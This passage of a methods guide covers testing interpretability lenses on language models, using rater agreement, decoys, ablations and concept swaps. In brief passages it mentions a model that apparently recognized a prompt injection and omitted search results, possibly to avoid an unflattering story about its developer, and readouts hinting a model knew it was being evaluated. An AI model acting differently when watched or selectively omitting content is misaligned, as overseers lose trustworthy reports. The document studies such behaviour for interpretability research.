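| Names the concept, or near-synonym | 30 (60%) | 3 (6%) | 57% |
| The same, or related | 42 (84%) | 30 (60%) | 60% |

The last column uses the same correction as for shuffled targets, but takes the rate of false hits from the decoys. Accepting related words adds 12 hits, which raises the hit rate from 60 to 84 percent, but the estimated share of concepts truly detected barely changes. Without the decoys, the higher hit rate would have looked like a large improvement.

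Two raters should label every item independently, and the tester has to decide beforehand how to score disagreements. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) keeps the lower of two scores, so an explanation gets a high score only if both raters gave it one. If two raters both say yes to 40 of 100 readouts and disagree about another 20, the hit rate is 40 percent under a rule that requires both to say yes and 60 percent under a rule that requires only one. Publishing each rater's labels with the readouts lets readers try the other rule.

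### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who label at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 readouts. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and the 20 disagreements are split evenly, so each rater says yes to 50. By chance, they would both say yes 0.5 × 0.5 of the time and both say no equally often, so pₑ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and

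κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Now suppose that the lens rarely shows the concept. Both raters say yes to 5 readouts, both say no to 85, and the 10 disagreements are again split evenly. Each rater says yes to 10, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The raters agree more often than in the first case, but kappa is lower because most of their agreement is about readouts that obviously show nothing. At least one rater saw the concept in 15 readouts, and both saw it in only 5 of those. In the first case, both saw it in 40 out of 60. If the claim is that a lens detects a rare concept, the 90 percent agreement rate is misleading, and kappa is closer to what we want to measure.

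Kappa is also less certain when one answer is rare. Its standard error is roughly √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.44 to 0.76 in the first case and 0.12 to 0.77 in the second. A hundred readouts are therefore too few to show how well raters agree about a concept they see in one readout out of ten.

Kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial" agreement, following Landis and Koch. These labels are arbitrary, and publishing the four counts behind the kappa is more useful. Kappa should also be computed separately for each lens. If one lens gives mostly words and the other mostly junk, raters will agree on many items because they can tell the two apart. The pooled kappa will then be high even if the raters disagree about which of the better lens's readouts show the concept.

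### LatentLens and the share of interpretable readouts

The largest use of labels like these is in models that take images as input. Such a model cuts an image into patches, and a small network called a connector turns each patch into a vector that enters the language model as a token's vector would. Nobody can say which word is correct for a patch of wall or sky, so readouts can't be scored by exact match. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many readouts made sense for their patches.

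LatentLens, a new method, runs about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and stores the vectors of their words at several layers. For each image patch, it finds the five stored vectors most similar to the patch's vector and returns the words they came from, without using the unembedding matrix.

GPT-5 received the image with a red box around the region, along with the five words from one lens, and labeled each word. It used "concrete" if the word named something visible in the box, "abstract" if the word described a related idea, and "global" if the word named something elsewhere in the image. A readout counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words received any of these labels.

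To check GPT-5, the researchers labeled 1,020 readouts by hand, with an average of 1.8 people labeling each one. GPT-5 agreed with the majority label on 84.4 percent of the readouts, with a kappa of 0.68. These figures imply chance agreement of about 51 percent, so yes and no labels must have been about equally common, and kappa isn't distorted here by one label being rare. However, the raters had also developed one of the three lenses they labeled, and the kappa pools all three.

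Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68 percent of LatentLens readouts were interpretable, compared with 24 percent for the logit lens. A lens that uses the input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix scored 32 percent. Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens for each of four models, the three on which the logit lens did worst and the one on which it did best.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
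|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens on three of the four models. It may be poorly suited to these models because it learns to match their next-token predictions, and at the image patches those predictions may mean very little. Training rewarded the models only for predicting the caption that follows the image.

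Part of LatentLens's lead could come from the form in which the judge saw the words. LatentLens returns whole words, and can assemble "belfry" from three fragments because it has access to the sentence they came from. The logit lens returns only the fragments. The judge also had no label for a correct prediction. On a picture of text, LatentLens showed "couch" where the logit lens showed "potato", presumably as the next word in "couch potato". The seven-label rubric would put "potato" under "predicts the output", which is more informative than a plain no.

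The judge also gave credit for words that fit almost any picture. Krojer and colleagues trained one model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. LatentLens's score fell by 34 points, but the judge still rated about 38 percent of readouts interpretable. The words that passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Decoys from other images would have revealed this problem, because "background" would fit the wrong image just as well. Still, the gap of 38 to 70 points on the four models is too large for these problems to explain, so LatentLens very probably gives more meaningful words for image patches than the other lenses. Krojer and colleagues didn't test text prompts with a known intermediate concept, so we don't know whether it would also do better for concepts like Mars.

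### Counting trash tokens

The R-lens developers counted "trash tokens", meaning tokens that seem "non-semantic, incoherent, or unrelated to the prompt". Their examples include "tav", a row of asterisks, half of the Chinese word for "awkward", and the Chinese word for "locking". By their count, the R-lens shows far fewer trash tokens than the J-lens in early layers.

This definition combines two labels that are better kept separate, "unreadable" and "unrelated to the prompt". A row of asterisks is unreadable whatever the prompt, but "locking" is an ordinary word, and to call it trash a rater has to judge it against the prompt and know some Chinese. In a multilingual model, raters should see a translation beside each foreign token, or they will label real words as junk. Even with translations, they may disagree. On one two-step question, the R-lens showed a Chinese phrase meaning "what is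 this?" as early as layer 6. The developers connect it with the model trying to work out the answer, but another rater could reasonably have called it unrelated.

A low trash count is a good reason to prefer a lens for browsing, but it isn't evidence that the lens detects more concepts. Words that repeat or resemble those in the prompt may have replaced the junk, such as the R-lens's "fifth" after "fourth". A lens that filters out junk, as the J++ lens does, will also have a low count regardless of its matrix. With all seven labels, a reader could see whether the share of tokens that name the concept rose as the share of unreadable ones fell.

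A high count doesn't show that a lens is wrong, either. Gurnee and colleagues say that some J-lens readouts make no sense to them even in the layers where the lens usually works. They don't know whether these readouts reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognize.

### Language models as raters

Labeling thousands of readouts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly give the rubric to a language model. There is little evidence on how well this works for lens readouts. Krojer and colleagues' check is the closest, and several studies have measured agreement on similar tasks.

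In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether replies from AI systems broke a written rule. The model agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how mixture-of-experts models route tokens, compared its model rater with two people in a blind test and found no significant difference between human-model and human-human agreement. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, the model judges agreed well with people about finished explanations of a model's inner workings, but much less about whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

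*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave raters a task with a right answer. They saw several texts that activate the same feature of a model, plus one intruder that doesn't, and had to pick out the intruder. The researchers then checked whether the task was easy for people and models on the same features.

| Study | What the raters judged | Model and people | People with each other |
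|---|---|---|---|
| Krojer and colleagues | whether any of five words fits an image region | κ = 0.68 | not reported |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | whether a reply breaks a rule | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.76 |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | finished explanations, on two measures | κ = 0.75 and 0.86 | not compared here |
| The same | soundness of a test plan | κ = 0.48 | also lower |
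| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | which text is the intruder | correlation 0.64 to 0.84 | correlation 0.87, on fewer features |

The results suggest that a good model can replace a second human rater on clear questions, but does worse where people are also unsure. The label "related" is less clear than "names the concept", so we would expect a model to be least reliable on "related", the label that most needs care. The choice of model also matters. In the intruder task, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27 percent of the time and had the lowest correlation with people.

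Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. On the intruder task, two of the models correlated at 0.91 with each other but at 0.78 and 0.84 with people. Models may share biases that people don't, such as a tendency to explain any list they are given. Adding more models as raters won't reveal a bias they all have.

The instructions can encourage or restrain this. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 investigate transcripts using the J-lens, they told it to treat a readout as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence" and to look for families of related words. They also warned it about noise at single layers and asked it to quote the exact line it relied on. In one case the readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called this weak evidence that the model knew it was being tested. It lost points because the benchmark's answer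 key came from another interpretability tool, which had detected such awareness. But the caution may have been justified, since nobody knows whether the other tool was right.

### Finding meaning in noise

Krojer and colleagues' training runs give an idea of how often a judge finds meaning where there is almost none. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, a connector has barely begun to learn, and the researchers describe its results as near-random. GPT-5 still labeled 11.7 percent of the LatentLens readouts interpretable. Some of these may have been real early successes, so the rate of false positives may be lower.

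The rate would be higher for longer lists. If each of the five words has the same independent chance p of seeming to fit, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.117, so p is about 2.5 percent. The chance that at least one word seems to fit then rises to 22 percent for ten words and 46 percent for 25. These figures are rough because the words in a real readout aren't independent, but a rater who searches the top 25 tokens for anything relevant could well find something in nearly half of all meaningless lists.

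The problem got worse when Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5, the model judge, the full sentences that LatentLens had retrieved instead of single words. GPT-5 sometimes found associations that probably weren't there, so they went back to single words. People seem to have handled the sentences better. In a hand-labeled sample of 50 readouts that GPT-5 had accepted, the preceding words helped in 64 percent of cases and misled in 8 percent.

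A test adapted from the intruder task avoids having to define what counts as related. The tester shows a rater one readout with five prompts and asks which prompt it came from. A rater who finds a meaning in every list gains no advantage, because four of the five prompts are wrong. The tester should first remove tokens that repeat any of the prompts or predict their answers, since those would reveal the match, and should include similar prompts, such as the Mars and Earth questions. Over 50 readouts, guessing gives 10 correct matches on average, and 16 or more only about 3 percent of the time.

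## Testing whether the model uses the concept that was read

Even if every rater finds Mars in a readout, the model may output "red" without using the concept of Mars. A lens only reads a vector, so testing whether later layers use the concept requires an intervention, such as changing the vector along the lens's "Mars" direction.

### Readable but unused

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can appear in a lens's readouts without the model using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish that never names the language, followed by one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the tokens of the question.

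| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the exchange changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it. It made little difference when the model had to continue the passage or spot a foreign sentence. The readout was correct in all four tasks, but in the last two the model relied on some other representation of the language.

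The same could happen with Mars if the model has memorized "the red planet".

### Removing a direction

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes one direction from the vector. If v is the lens's direction for "Mars" at some layer and h is the residual-stream vector, the new vector is

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

The fraction measures how much of v the vector contains, so subtracting that much of v leaves none in h′. The part of the vector at right angles to v stays the same. If later layers use v to look up the planet's color, "red" should become less likely.

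Gurnee and colleagues ablated a concept's lens direction and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after. On multihop prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The paper's text mentions only the readout position, but a figure caption mentions all positions, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code to see where the direction was removed.

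The R-lens developers ran a similar test on 30 multihop questions. They removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers to each question before the ablation and eight after, and used a small language model, GPT 5.4 nano, to judge which were correct. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions, especially on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

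The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. In these, the R-lens had no such advantage when the developers ablated only the first half of the layers, where it is supposed to help most. Taking eight samples per question reduces the noise from random sampling, but the test still has only 30 independent questions.

A basic weakness of ablation as evidence is that many kinds of damage to a model would make "red" less likely. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish a change to "blue" from a change to "the".

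### Exchanging Mars for Earth

A swap makes a more specific prediction. If the tester exchanges Mars for Earth inside the model, the answer should change from "red" to "blue". Gurnee and colleagues do this with a *lens-coordinate swap*. They put the two directions side by side in a matrix V = [v_Mars v_Earth] and compute

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c contains two coordinates, the amounts of v_Mars and v_Earth in h. V† is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two coordinates.

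The pseudoinverse corrects for overlap between the directions. Suppose both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5. The dot product of h is 5.5 with v_Mars and 3.5 with v_Earth, which seems to suggest that h contains a lot of Earth. But if a and b are the amounts of Mars and Earth, then a + 0.5b = 5.5 and 0.5a + b = 3.5, so a = 5 and b = 1. Most of the 3.5 came from Mars. The swap gives

h′ = h − 4v_Mars + 4v_Earth

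and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Had the amounts been 1.2 and 1, the swap would have moved the vector by only 0.2 along each direction. A swap therefore does little when the lens barely finds the original concept.

Gurnee and colleagues made 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, and 76 produced the right new answer. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked, and the lens also showed number words most weakly. Doubling the size of the change raised the number of successful swaps to 101.

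The main test used 50 two-step questions, with each swap applied at every token position. For example, when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model normally answers "8", but it answered "6" after a swap from "spider" to "ant". J-lens swaps put the right new answer first on 54 percent of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Logit-lens and tuned-lens swaps worked substantially less often on all three models. With only 50 questions, each percentage is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so Haiku's lower rate may be partly chance.

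A tester should also choose the swap's layers and strength using the tuning prompts, separately for each lens. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian-lens* page, smaller models are easy to push too far, and swaps on them work better over fewer layers.

### Splitting a concept vector

These results show that J-lens directions affect the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the model's vector just before it answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts.

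They then split each concept vector into the closest match they could build by adding positive multiples of at most 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, which accounted for about 93 percent of the concept vector's variance. They call the set of all vectors that can be built this way from a few J-lens vectors the *J-space*.

In the first experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another, rescaling every change to the same size, and checked whether the new item was among the model's top five outputs.

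The second experiment used 90 two-step questions. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over prompts that hint at it in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. This time they allowed 25 J-lens vectors and required the new answer to come first.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
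|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works by itself. When the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space, the remainder lost nearly all its effect.

The results for two-step questions are more relevant for a concept like Mars. They are good evidence that the J-lens finds most of what matters in a representation derived without it. However, 25 J-lens vectors can represent more than the concept's name. The J-space part of a vector for China might include "Beijing", which would help the model answer a question about the capital.

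### Does the intervention just make the model say a word?

A J-lens direction, by definition, makes the model more likely to say a particular word. After a model had silently chosen soccer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped in the direction for rugby, and the model reported "Rugby". The swap could have changed the model's choice, or it could only have pushed the model to say "Rugby".

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives a reason to take the objection seriously. Adding a direction to the vector changes the output scores by roughly the scores that the unembedding matrix gives that direction. A successful push toward "Paris" may therefore show only that the direction lines up with "Paris" in the unembedding matrix. Across five models and 24 concept families, the logit lens's peak accuracy predicted how far such additions could raise the probability of a chosen answer,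 with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

A swap might change the output only by pushing the model toward the swapped-in word. The best way to check for this is to measure a word that the tester didn't swap in. For example, a push toward "Earth" doesn't explain the answer "blue", and a push toward "ant" doesn't explain "6". Gurnee and colleagues also found that the same swap from France to China changed the model's answers for the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China.

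Their arithmetic example is even harder to explain as a push toward a word. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The researchers inserted the same number both times, but the model used it differently depending on which intermediate result it replaced.

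The objection is stronger when the model writes a long reply. As Nanda points out, removing directions such as "fake" may simply stop the model from writing those words, which can change what it does next. Single-token answers avoid this problem.

### Does the swapped concept contain the answer?

The "Mars" direction might point partly toward "red", and the "Earth" direction partly toward "blue". Swapping the two directions would then also swap the colors, and the model would output "blue" even if it never looked up a planet's color.

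To test for this, the tester swaps "red" directly for "blue" and compares the two swaps at the same layers. If the planet swap works only through the colors hidden in it, both swaps should start to work at about the same layer. If the model identifies the planet first, the planet swap should work in earlier layers, before the model has computed a color. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer.

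This is fairly strong evidence for that model, although it comes only from trials where the swap succeeded. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts, so the control has to be run again for each new model.

The question about moons is another check, because the same swap from Mars to Earth should change "red" to "blue" on the color prompt and "two" to "one" on the moons prompt. The direction could contain both a color and a number rather than the planet, but this becomes less plausible with each new question for which the swap produces the correct answer for Earth.

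### Is a larger effect just a larger disturbance?

Ablation removes more from a vector that points strongly along the ablated direction. If the vector at "is" contains more of the J-lens's "Mars" direction than of the logit lens's, removing the J-lens direction disturbs the model more. This could account for some of the doubled KL divergence, but not for the gap between 88 and 5 percent in the naming experiment, where all changes had the same size.

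Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b, using changes of equal size. They raised the score of a topic, converted the scores back into a vector, and checked whether the model's text mentioned the topic. The logit lens generally did better than the tuned lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which break vectors down into learned features. This suggests that, at least for making a model mention a topic, *Understanding AI from the Inside* is too harsh when it says that the logit lens and tuned lens largely lack value for interventions.

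The usual control is a random direction of equal size. If the swap changes the vector by δ = h′ − h, the tester instead adds a random vector r with the same length:

h_control = h + ‖δ‖ r / ‖r‖

A random direction is a weak control, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions may have little effect on the answer. A stricter control uses the direction of another concept of the same kind. For the Mars prompt, the tester could move the vector the same distance in the direction from Venus to Jupiter, which shouldn't produce "blue".

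Gurnee and colleagues used a control like this in their experiment where models had to avoid naming an implied concept, such as France after a sentence about croissants and the Louvre. Removing the "France" direction in earlier layers made the model wrongly name France about five times as often. An equal-sized change along another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The result also counts against the idea that the "France" direction merely pushes the model to say the word, since removing it made the model say "France" more often.

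The tester should also check for side effects. Bhalla and colleagues found that interventions often made the text less coherent, and that asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Billa measured how much each intervention changed the output on 50 unrelated prompts. For example, after a swap from Mars to Earth, a model should still complete "the opposite of hot is" with "cold".

### Directions that give a misleading effect

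Intervening on a direction can change the output as if the direction stored a concept, even when the model doesn't normally use it that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that takes a number x, stores (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always x. The first entry varies with x but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

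For x = 1, the network stores (1, 0, 1). If we copy in the state for x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the stored vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction stored x, but the network normally passes x to the output through the third entry, which didn't change.

The same thing can happen in a real model. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change which of two names the model chose to complete a sentence. In one feed-forward layer, copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while copying the layer's whole state slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

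Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream, where lenses work, are less prone to this illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

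More recent work supports part of that reply by showing how much the training objective matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the fact that a trained direction often has a larger effect than the whole vector it belongs to. In Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream test, for example, the trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7 percent and the whole vector by only 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes,

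effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

The rest of the vector must therefore have moved the output back by about 17 points. Training that rewards a larger effect favors directions whose effect the rest of the vector counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence.

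Lenses should be less vulnerable because nobody trains their directions to make a particular swap succeed. But a tester who tries many layer ranges and strengths and keeps the most effective combination introduces some of the same bias.

Copying a whole vector gives a reference for judging the size of the lens swap's effect. The tester copies the vector at "is" from the prompt about the third planet into the prompt about the fourth, at the same layer. If the lens swap favors "blue" over "red" by more than the whole-vector copy does, the extra effect shouldn't count as evidence for the lens.

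A further check is to find the relevant layers without the lens. For the arithmetic prompt, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over many prompts with the same intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 (on their scale from 0 to 100), and changing 42 did so only around layer 79. The J-lens first showed each number clearly at these same depths.

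### Why detection still needs its own test

A causal test supports the claim that a lens detects concepts, but it can't replace a detection test. Adding enough of the "Earth" direction might produce "blue" even if the model had never represented Mars. The lens could also have an effective "Mars" direction and still rank "Mars" below hundreds of irrelevant tokens. Swap rates don't measure how reliably the lens detects a concept, so recovery scores and false-alarm rates are still needed.

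A failed intervention doesn't refute a detection either, as the Spanish passage shows. Other parts of the model may also compensate for an ablation, or the lens's direction may capture too little of the concept. For names with several tokens, the direction for the first fragment is often not enough. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven by swapping the "tch" direction for the "beeth" direction, but they could with the template lens.

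The tester should run both tests on the same prompts and compare the results for each prompt. Suppose swaps work on 70 percent of the prompts where the lens ranks the concept in its top ten, and on 65 percent of those where it doesn't. The lens's directions would then be useful for changing answers, but its readouts would be a poor guide to which concepts the model is using.

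## Wording the claim that the evidence supports

After running both tests, the tester could describe the same readout as "Mars ranked third at layer 20" or "the model was thinking about Mars", but the second claim needs much more evidence.

### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A token reached the top k | "Mars" ranked third in the J-lens readout at layer 20, at the token "is" | one readout |
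| A lens can read the concept from this layer | at layer 20, the J-lens distinguishes Mars from Earth | many prompts, including matched pairs, and the rate of false hits |
| One lens reads it better or earlier than another | the J-lens finds more concepts than the logit lens | both lenses on the same prompts, with equal tuning and a threshold or onset rule chosen in advance |
| The model uses the concept | the model uses Mars to work out the color | an intervention that changes the answer as predicted, with controls |
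| The model is "thinking about" the concept | the model is thinking about Mars | a definition of thinking, and a test of each ability it includes |

The claims get stronger down the table, but a tester doesn't have to establish all of them in order. An intervention can show that the model uses the concept of Mars without any comparison between lenses. A lens can also beat the logit lens at finding that concept even if the model never uses it.

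Researchers working with probes had to learn to distinguish the first two claims. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech and to predict labels they had randomly assigned to words. Some probes did well on both tasks. Such a probe can memorize words, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about what the model's vectors represent. Shuffled targets are a similar safeguard for lenses.

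### What "thinking about" adds

Yan and colleagues interpret a J-lens readout as an expectation over future readouts. On this interpretation, "Mars" in the readout means that the vector tends to make the model more likely to write "Mars", now or later. To claim that the model is thinking about Mars, a writer would also need to explain what thinking involves beyond this tendency.

Gurnee and colleagues describe candidates for a model's thoughts as representations that the model can report, hold in mind on request, reason with and use for many different tasks. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

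To test whether the model could report a concept, researchers told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the activations for the user's message. The model named the added concept in most trials, and it didn't write "lightning" earlier in its reply. If the direction simply pushed the model to write the word, it should have affected the earlier text too.

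This is good evidence that the model can report such concepts, but it doesn't show that every word in a readout is a thought. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts when the model was only continuing a Spanish passage, and swapping it for "French" made little difference to the continuation. The experiments support the claim "the model could name the language if asked", but "the model was thinking about Spanish" suggests more than they show.

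Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, and repeated this for 40 concepts. The word "damn" reached the J-lens's top five on 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for the same model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The word never reached the top five when they told the model to think about the concept. They tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model assesses its own thinking. But they add that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, might produce the word. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help separate these explanations, but the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were few successful ones to compare.

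### Three published sentences, reworded

Each of these sentences goes about one step further than the evidence behind it.

| Source and subject | Published wording | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, on the first third of the layers | "the J-space carries essentially no meaningful content" | the J-lens shows little that we can interpret in these layers |
| The same, on a model that recognized a prompt injection | "which led it to omit mention of the results entirely" | the readout suggested that the model recognized a prompt injection, and its reply left out the results |
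| *Understanding AI from the Inside*, on the older lenses | "interventional utility is largely absent from logit lens and tuned lens" | on multihop prompts, removing their directions had about half the effect of removing J-lens directions |

The original sentence about the prompt injection makes a causal claim, but Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention in that case. They could test the claim by removing the "fake" and "injection" directions inside the invented search results and checking whether the model then mentions those results. Until someone does this, other explanations remain possible, and the model may, for example, have avoided repeating an unflattering story about its developer.

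*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) makes claims that match the strength of its evidence. It applies the logit lens to three models at the first token of their written reasoning, and finds that Qwen-3 shifts toward English at an earlier layer than the other two. It calls this "suggestive rather than causal evidence". Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the lens couldn't support a claim about Japanese specifically, and the study reports only English and non-English tokens.

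### Chosen examples and missing readouts

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six prompts. They say they chose these prompts to illustrate two failures: the logit lens becomes noisy in earlier layers, and the tuned lens skips to the answer. On the planet prompt, for example, the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, while the J-lens shows "color".

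The figure shows what these failures look like, but it can't show how common they are. Someone who saw only the figure would probably expect the J-lens to be far ahead of the logit lens on multihop prompts, but its measured lead there was modest. A lens that finds the concept on only one prompt in ten will still give about six successes in 60 prompts, enough to fill a figure like this one.

Even examples that nobody picked to make a point can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. For the same neuron, the top sentences from one dataset often suggested a clear concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. Similarly, a lens result from one family of prompts may not hold for other kinds of text.

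One remedy is to publish a random sample next to the chosen examples. Gurnee and colleagues do this in another experiment, which tests how removing J-space content changes the way a model describes its experience. They publish 50 randomly sampled responses for each set of prompts. Someone testing a lens could do the same with its readouts.

Leaving out unreadable readouts also makes a lens look better. Suppose a tester collects 100 readouts, of which 45 show the concept, 15 show other words and 40 are unreadable. The success rate is 45 percent across all the readouts but 75 percent across the readable ones. Gurnee and colleagues warn that people who use the J-lens on new text will encounter readouts that make no sense, and say they haven't studied systematically how often this happens. We therefore can't estimate from their examples what share of J-lens readouts is interpretable.

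### When a readout shows nothing

In one transcript that Gurnee and colleagues gave their model investigator, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. The investigator had to decide whether the model had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". It found no Russian-specific tokens in the readouts and answered that "there are no Russian-specific representations before 'vodka'". But the readouts showed only the top 25 tokens at layer 71, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that no Russian-specific token was among them at the positions it checked. A different tool, which describes a vector in sentences, had found signs of a Russian user there, although that tool may be unreliable too.

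Word lists can create the same problem. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens are words such as "false", "incorrect" or "myth". A low count means that the lens rarely ranks those words highly. The model may still doubt the statement in other terms, or it may not have assessed it at all. Failure with one list is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, so it is better to test several lists, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does.

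Before reporting that a concept is missing, the tester should try the lens on a case where the concept is almost certainly present. For falsehood, this could be a statement that the model labels false when asked. If the lens doesn't detect the concept there either, failing to detect it elsewhere is very little evidence that it is missing.

### Are the early layers empty?

The most important dispute about claims of absence concerns the first third of the layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-lens fails there or the early layers contain nothing for it to detect. Most of their evidence for a boundary at about layer 38 (on their scale from 0 to 100) comes from the J-lens itself, so it can't be used to tell which is true. For instance, the J-lens's directions in early layers all lie in a small part of the available space, which might also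 happen if the lens were failing.

One of their experiments tests for a change at this boundary without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. As they gradually changed the blend, the model's vector in early layers also changed gradually, but from about layer 38 onward it switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that something in the model does change there, but the early vectors aren't empty, since they reflect both countries. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens readouts after only a few layers, so "essentially no meaningful content" is too strong even as a description of those readouts.

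The R-lens developers draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that early layers clearly do have something for a lens to show, because the R-lens gives relevant words there. For the larger models they tested, their results are convincing evidence that early layers contain readable information related to the text, but not that this information is of the same kind as in later layers. For example, "Japan" at the token "sushi" may be only an association.

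The developers' ablations in the first half of the layers suggest that the model also uses the early content. However, the effect could come mostly from the layers between 38 and 50 percent of the depth, where the J-lens already works on Claude. A better test would remove the directions only in the layers before the J-lens starts to work. That boundary would have to be measured in the same open model, since it may be at a different depth than in Claude.

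### Does the model think in English?

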